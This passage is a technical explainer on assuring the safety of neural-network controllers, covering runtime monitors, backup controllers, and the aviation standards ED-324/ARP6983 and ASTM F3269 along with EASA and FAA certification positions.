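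The plant can approach a forbidden state without triggering an alarm. In the random-walk example, a valid certificate allows one run in five to end in harm. After the wear, even a monitor with ideal stakes would need about 600 steps to raise an alarm, but the average run lasts 18. If the monitor carried its wealth over from one run to the next, it would need about 33 runs to raise an alarm, and about a dozen of them would end in a forbidden state.

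### Responding in time

A monitor only detects violations, so a safety guarantee also needs a response, such as a switch to a backup controller, that still works when the alarm comes. In the method of Henzinger and colleagues, the warning time $H$ has to be long enough for this response to work. For a car that needs 3.75 seconds to stop from 30 m/s, $H$ must be at least 3.75 seconds, so with observations every 0.1 seconds, each check must extend 3.95 seconds ahead. If the alarm sounds, the previous check has shown that the car would be safe for 3.75 seconds without intervention. Under full braking, the car travels less far in that time than it would have without intervention, so it stops safely.

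An aircraft cannot just stop, so the alarm must come while the backup controller can still recover the aircraft. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a response may come too late if the plant is already close to leaving the safe set.

Statistical monitors are usually too slow to trigger an emergency manoeuvre. At ten observations per second, a delay of 732 observations is more than a minute. The monitors are better suited to gradual faults such as wear, where operators can respond by taking the machine out of service. Cao and colleagues reduced the number of unsafe runs of a learned robot policy by connecting their monitors to a predefined intervention, but this does not guarantee that the intervention will come in time.

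The fault that triggers the alarm may also make the backup controller fail. For example, if a rod is heavier than the model assumes, a backup designed with the same model may drop it too. The proof that the backup is safe must therefore hold under the model errors that the monitor is meant to detect.

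## How regulated sectors use both kinds of evidence

A company that wants to put a learned controller on a certified aircraft needs approval from an aviation authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A Lyapunov proof or a runtime monitor can be part of the case for approval, but the authorities also ask for evidence that neither provides. The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers the development of the learned component, and another standard, ASTM F3269, covers a protective layer around it.

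### What a stability proof leaves out

Conventional airborne software starts from written requirements, and engineers trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network's weights have no such readable link to requirements. The usual measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the code also becomes useless, because every input activates all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore score 100 per cent.

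A stability proof can show that a controller meets a requirement only if the requirement is about stability. For example, a proof of asymptotic stability would not show that an aircraft returns to its commanded altitude within 10 seconds or overshoots by at most 30 m.

The applicant must also define where and how the system will operate. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking for the boundaries of this operational domain and for evidence that covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The domain might include a range of payloads, winds and temperatures, but a region of attraction is a set of states for one model, so if the payload can vary, the proof has to hold for every permitted payload. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* finds that EASA gives little guidance on turning these assumptions into evidence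 about the learned component.

A proof about the ideal network does not cover its implementation, which needs separate evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to document every conversion between the training environment and the aircraft, and to show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If developers later change the onboard hardware or software platform, they must carry out an impact analysis to determine which evidence needs reassessment.

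Authorities also limit how often dangerous failures may occur. For large airliners, the limit is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and about one "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, in 100,000. Testing cannot confirm the limit for catastrophic failures, because that would take three billion hours without a failure at 95 per cent confidence. Confirming the limit for major failures would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A Lyapunov proof rules out divergence under stated assumptions, but it does not give a failure rate, because it does not show how often a sensor will break or the wind will exceed the assumed bound.

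Nobody can measure the rate of undiscovered design errors in software, so aviation grades software by the worst effect of its failure and requires more evidence for higher levels. Design assurance level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, B where hazardous, C where major and D where minor.

Finally, the applicant must explain what happens when something goes wrong. EASA's questions cover alerts, override, recovery and the detection of unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. An offline proof does not provide this explanation, because it covers only situations in which its assumptions hold.

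### ED-324/ARP6983: evidence about the learned component

Since 2019, two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been jointly developing a standard for aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. In early December 2026 it was still a draft, with publication planned for 31 December according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives the previous target as June 2026. A first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

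Under the draft standard, engineers write requirements for the learned component, collect and check the data, train the model and verify it. Before building the model into conventional software or hardware, they must make sure that the conversion will preserve its performance. Existing standards still apply to that software or hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the committee also considered guidance from other sectors, including UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous road vehicles.

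The draft that the committee presented in August 2025 applies to aircraft with or without a crew and to air traffic systems, but it has strict limits:

- The model must learn offline from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stay fixed in service.
- The system must not require a design assurance level above C.
- Information security and human factors are outside its scope.

These limits exclude many of the controllers that researchers have tried to verify. A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not qualify, even if it has been proved stable. A network that imitates a predictive controller, like the one for the chemical reactor, learns from labelled examples, so an aircraft controller of that type could qualify if its failure would be no worse than major. But a network that alone keeps a passenger aircraft under control would not qualify, because it would need level A.

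EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning in June 2027, and requirements based on it would presumably come later. Researchers are also working on cases above level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), for example, develops a structured safety argument for a level A system that lines an aircraft up with the runway.

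### ASTM F3269: evidence about the protective layer

ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), instead allows an aircraft to use a function that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process. Such a "complex function" could be a neural network or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. Assured components monitor the aircraft and hand control to a recovery function when necessary, as in Simplex. The more dangerous a failure of the complex function would be, the more rigorously engineers must develop these components.

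F3269 adds an input manager to the basic Simplex scheme. It rejects or marks invalid data and checks whether independent measurements are consistent. The recovery function may use only data that has passed through the input manager.

The designer must calculate where the protection works. Let $D_{RF_i}$ be the set of operating points where design-time evidence shows that recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe or recover the lost function. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the set where such evidence shows that monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour. The layer's coverage is then

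$$D_{\mathrm{RTA}}=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big),$$

and the designer must ensure that the system operates only inside it. A certified region of attraction for the recovery controller could supply one of the sets $D_{RF_i}$, provided that it lies inside the allowed set. The runtime method therefore still depends on offline evidence, although the evidence concerns the recovery controller instead of the network.

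Suppose a drone has a hover controller that works in winds up to 10 m/s and a parachute that works at heights of 60 m or more. If its monitor works everywhere, the drone may fly in a 12 m/s wind at 80 m, but not at 40 m, where neither recovery function works.

Delay reduces the usable region. F3269 requires the designer to account for all the time between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery. If the drone can descend at 8 m/s and the parachute takes half a second to trigger, the drone can lose up to 4 m before the parachute triggers. In strong wind, the monitor must therefore act by the time the drone has descended to 64 m.

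The coverage formula can overstate coverage if different monitors detect different faults. Suppose one monitor detects boundary violations at any height, while another detects excessive bank only below 50 m. The union of their sets includes every height, but neither monitor detects excessive bank at 80 m. A separate requirement addresses this by obliging the monitor to detect any behaviour that indicates the aircraft will leave its safe state.

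The two standards differ as follows:

| | ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | ASTM F3269-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject of the evidence | The learned component | The monitor, switch, input manager and recovery functions |
| Permitted learning method | Offline supervised learning | Any |
| Highest design assurance level | C | No fixed limit, but the layer must meet the level that the hazard requires |
| Intended use | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft, air traffic systems | Mainly uncrewed aircraft |
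| Status in December 2026 | Unpublished | Published in November 2021 |

Meeting F3269 does not guarantee approval. When ASTM wrote this version, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions, and the committee hoped the standard would provide a way to do so. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including an FAA employee, wrote a paper on the reasoning behind the revision. This shows that the FAA was involved, but not that it would accept a particular design.

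### What the authorities have decided so far

EASA classifies AI systems by their level of human involvement. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with a person and may act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. A network that flies an uncrewed aircraft by itself would be Level 3.

EASA's second concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as an initial set of usable objectives that can support applications until formal rules exist. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third version that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. The binding rules are further behind. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first proposal for these rules covers systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to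 them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

The role of formal methods in this guidance is not yet settled. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal analysis of neural networks and runtime monitors as ways to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* adds that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools or methods to use. A developer may therefore offer a formal proof, but cannot know in advance how much weight the regulator will give it.

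EASA's technical objectives include a measurable bound on how well the model generalises to new data, and robustness to small changes in its inputs. EASA managed a two-year research project on data, generalisation and robustness to find practical ways of meeting such objectives. Generalisation and robustness concern the network's output for a given input, whereas a Lyapunov function proves stability of the closed loop. A network can have both properties and still destabilise the plant, so a controller also needs evidence about the closed loop.

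When developers cannot fully explain how a model works, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. A runtime monitor with a backup controller could be one such measure, and it would supplement rather than replace the evidence about the network.

EASA also wants operators to monitor systems throughout their service life, to detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and misuse. Recorded data should support this monitoring and accident investigations. Statistical certificate monitors would suit long-term monitoring well, although they are usually too slow for emergencies.

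The FAA has proceeded case by case. An early case involved a small Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. The company chose this function partly because it needed only design assurance level D. It documented the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The case shows that the existing process can accommodate a neural network, but the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion, and the network needed no stability proof because it only gives advice.

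Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA worries about ED-324's emphasis on the development process. The agency would prefer more evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, its behaviour outside the operating domain and its sensitivity to changes in the input. Formal verification should fit this preference well, because it examines the trained network regardless of how the developer produced it. For instance, a bound on the policy's slope directly measures sensitivity.

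*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (US, June 2026) evaluates current verification methods, runtime assurance and contingency management. It concludes that safety-critical use requires significant advances in assurance and certification, including better ways to manage model uncertainty, and recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. The research ended in September 2024, before Hyperlyve and other recent verifiers appeared. These probably don't change the conclusion much, since the newer proofs for neural controllers still concern pendulums, two-link arms and similarly small systems.

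### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. Its initial approvals will focus on fixed models. The ED-324 draft excludes models that adapt, and EASA's guidance separates training from operation.

The reason is that an offline proof covers only the weights for which it was made. In the sampling example with the plant $\dot x=x+u$, let the policy be $u=-wx$, so that $w$ is its only weight. At ten updates a second,

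$$x_{k+1}=(1.105-0.105\,w)\,x_k .$$

The loop is stable at the original value, $w=11$. If learning in service raises $w$ to 21, each step multiplies the state by −1.10 and the loop diverges.

An offline proof can allow for some learning. For any $w$ between 2 and 19, the distance from the target shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step, even if $w$ changes at every step. A controller can therefore learn within this range without losing its guarantee. An ordinary learning algorithm does not restrict $w$ to such a range, so engineers would have to enforce it. With thousands of weights, a useful range would also be much harder to find and verify.

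A developer can train a policy by reinforcement learning and freeze it before submitting it for approval, so that it does not learn in service. ED-324 excludes such a policy because of its training method. It also excludes a supervised model that retrains itself in flight, because that model keeps changing.

F3269 is more flexible because it permits upgrades to the complex function after certification and is meant to keep any resulting changes to the approval small. An appendix describes runtime assurance for an adaptive neural flight controller on an uncrewed aircraft. As in Simplex, the safety argument does not depend on the network's weights. But an update can change how often the network triggers a recovery, so any failure-rate estimate based on the old network needs rechecking.

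### Whether runtime protection is enough

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that unexpected behavior in the learned component is acceptable if the architecture keeps it from affecting safety. On this view, engineers do not need a proof of the network, though ideally they would verify the architecture with formal methods. ASTM likewise presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for the complex function. The case for this approach is strong because a backup controller and a switch are usually far easier to verify than a large network.

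F3269 recommends against using runtime assurance to compensate for a poorly designed complex function, and it instructs designers to limit false alarms and rapid switching.

Frequent intervention is a safety problem as well as a nuisance. If the network triggers $\lambda$ recoveries per flight hour and each fails with probability $p$, the rate of failed recoveries is

$$\lambda p .$$

Suppose an authority accepts one lost drone per 100,000 flight hours. If the network triggers a recovery every hour, at most one recovery in 100,000 may fail. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 successful tests in a row. If the network triggers a recovery only once in 1,000 hours, 1 per cent of recoveries may fail, and 299 successful tests in a row are enough. Evidence that the network rarely triggers a recovery therefore makes the backup much easier to approve.

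Flight tests can show how often the backup intervenes without a formal proof, provided that they represent service conditions. A proof that the network keeps the system below the switching threshold under bounded disturbances would be stronger evidence, since only larger disturbances or violated assumptions could then trigger the backup. A proof of asymptotic stability is less useful because a stable trajectory can still cross the threshold.

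Design-time evidence about the network is most needed where no recovery function works. The drone at 40 m in a 12 m/s wind can neither hover safely nor use its parachute. The operator has to prohibit flight in those conditions, add another recovery function or show that the network itself is safe. F3269 does not provide for the last option, because its scope excludes operation outside the layer's coverage.

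Shared sensors are a problem for both kinds of evidence because one false reading can corrupt the inputs to the network, the monitor and the backup together. The input manager can catch an impossible value, or one that conflicts with an independent sensor, but not a plausible error that affects every source. A stability proof for the network doesn't cover such an error if it assumes the measured state is correct. Engineers therefore need design-time evidence about the sensors, including how large their errors can be and whether one fault can affect several of them.
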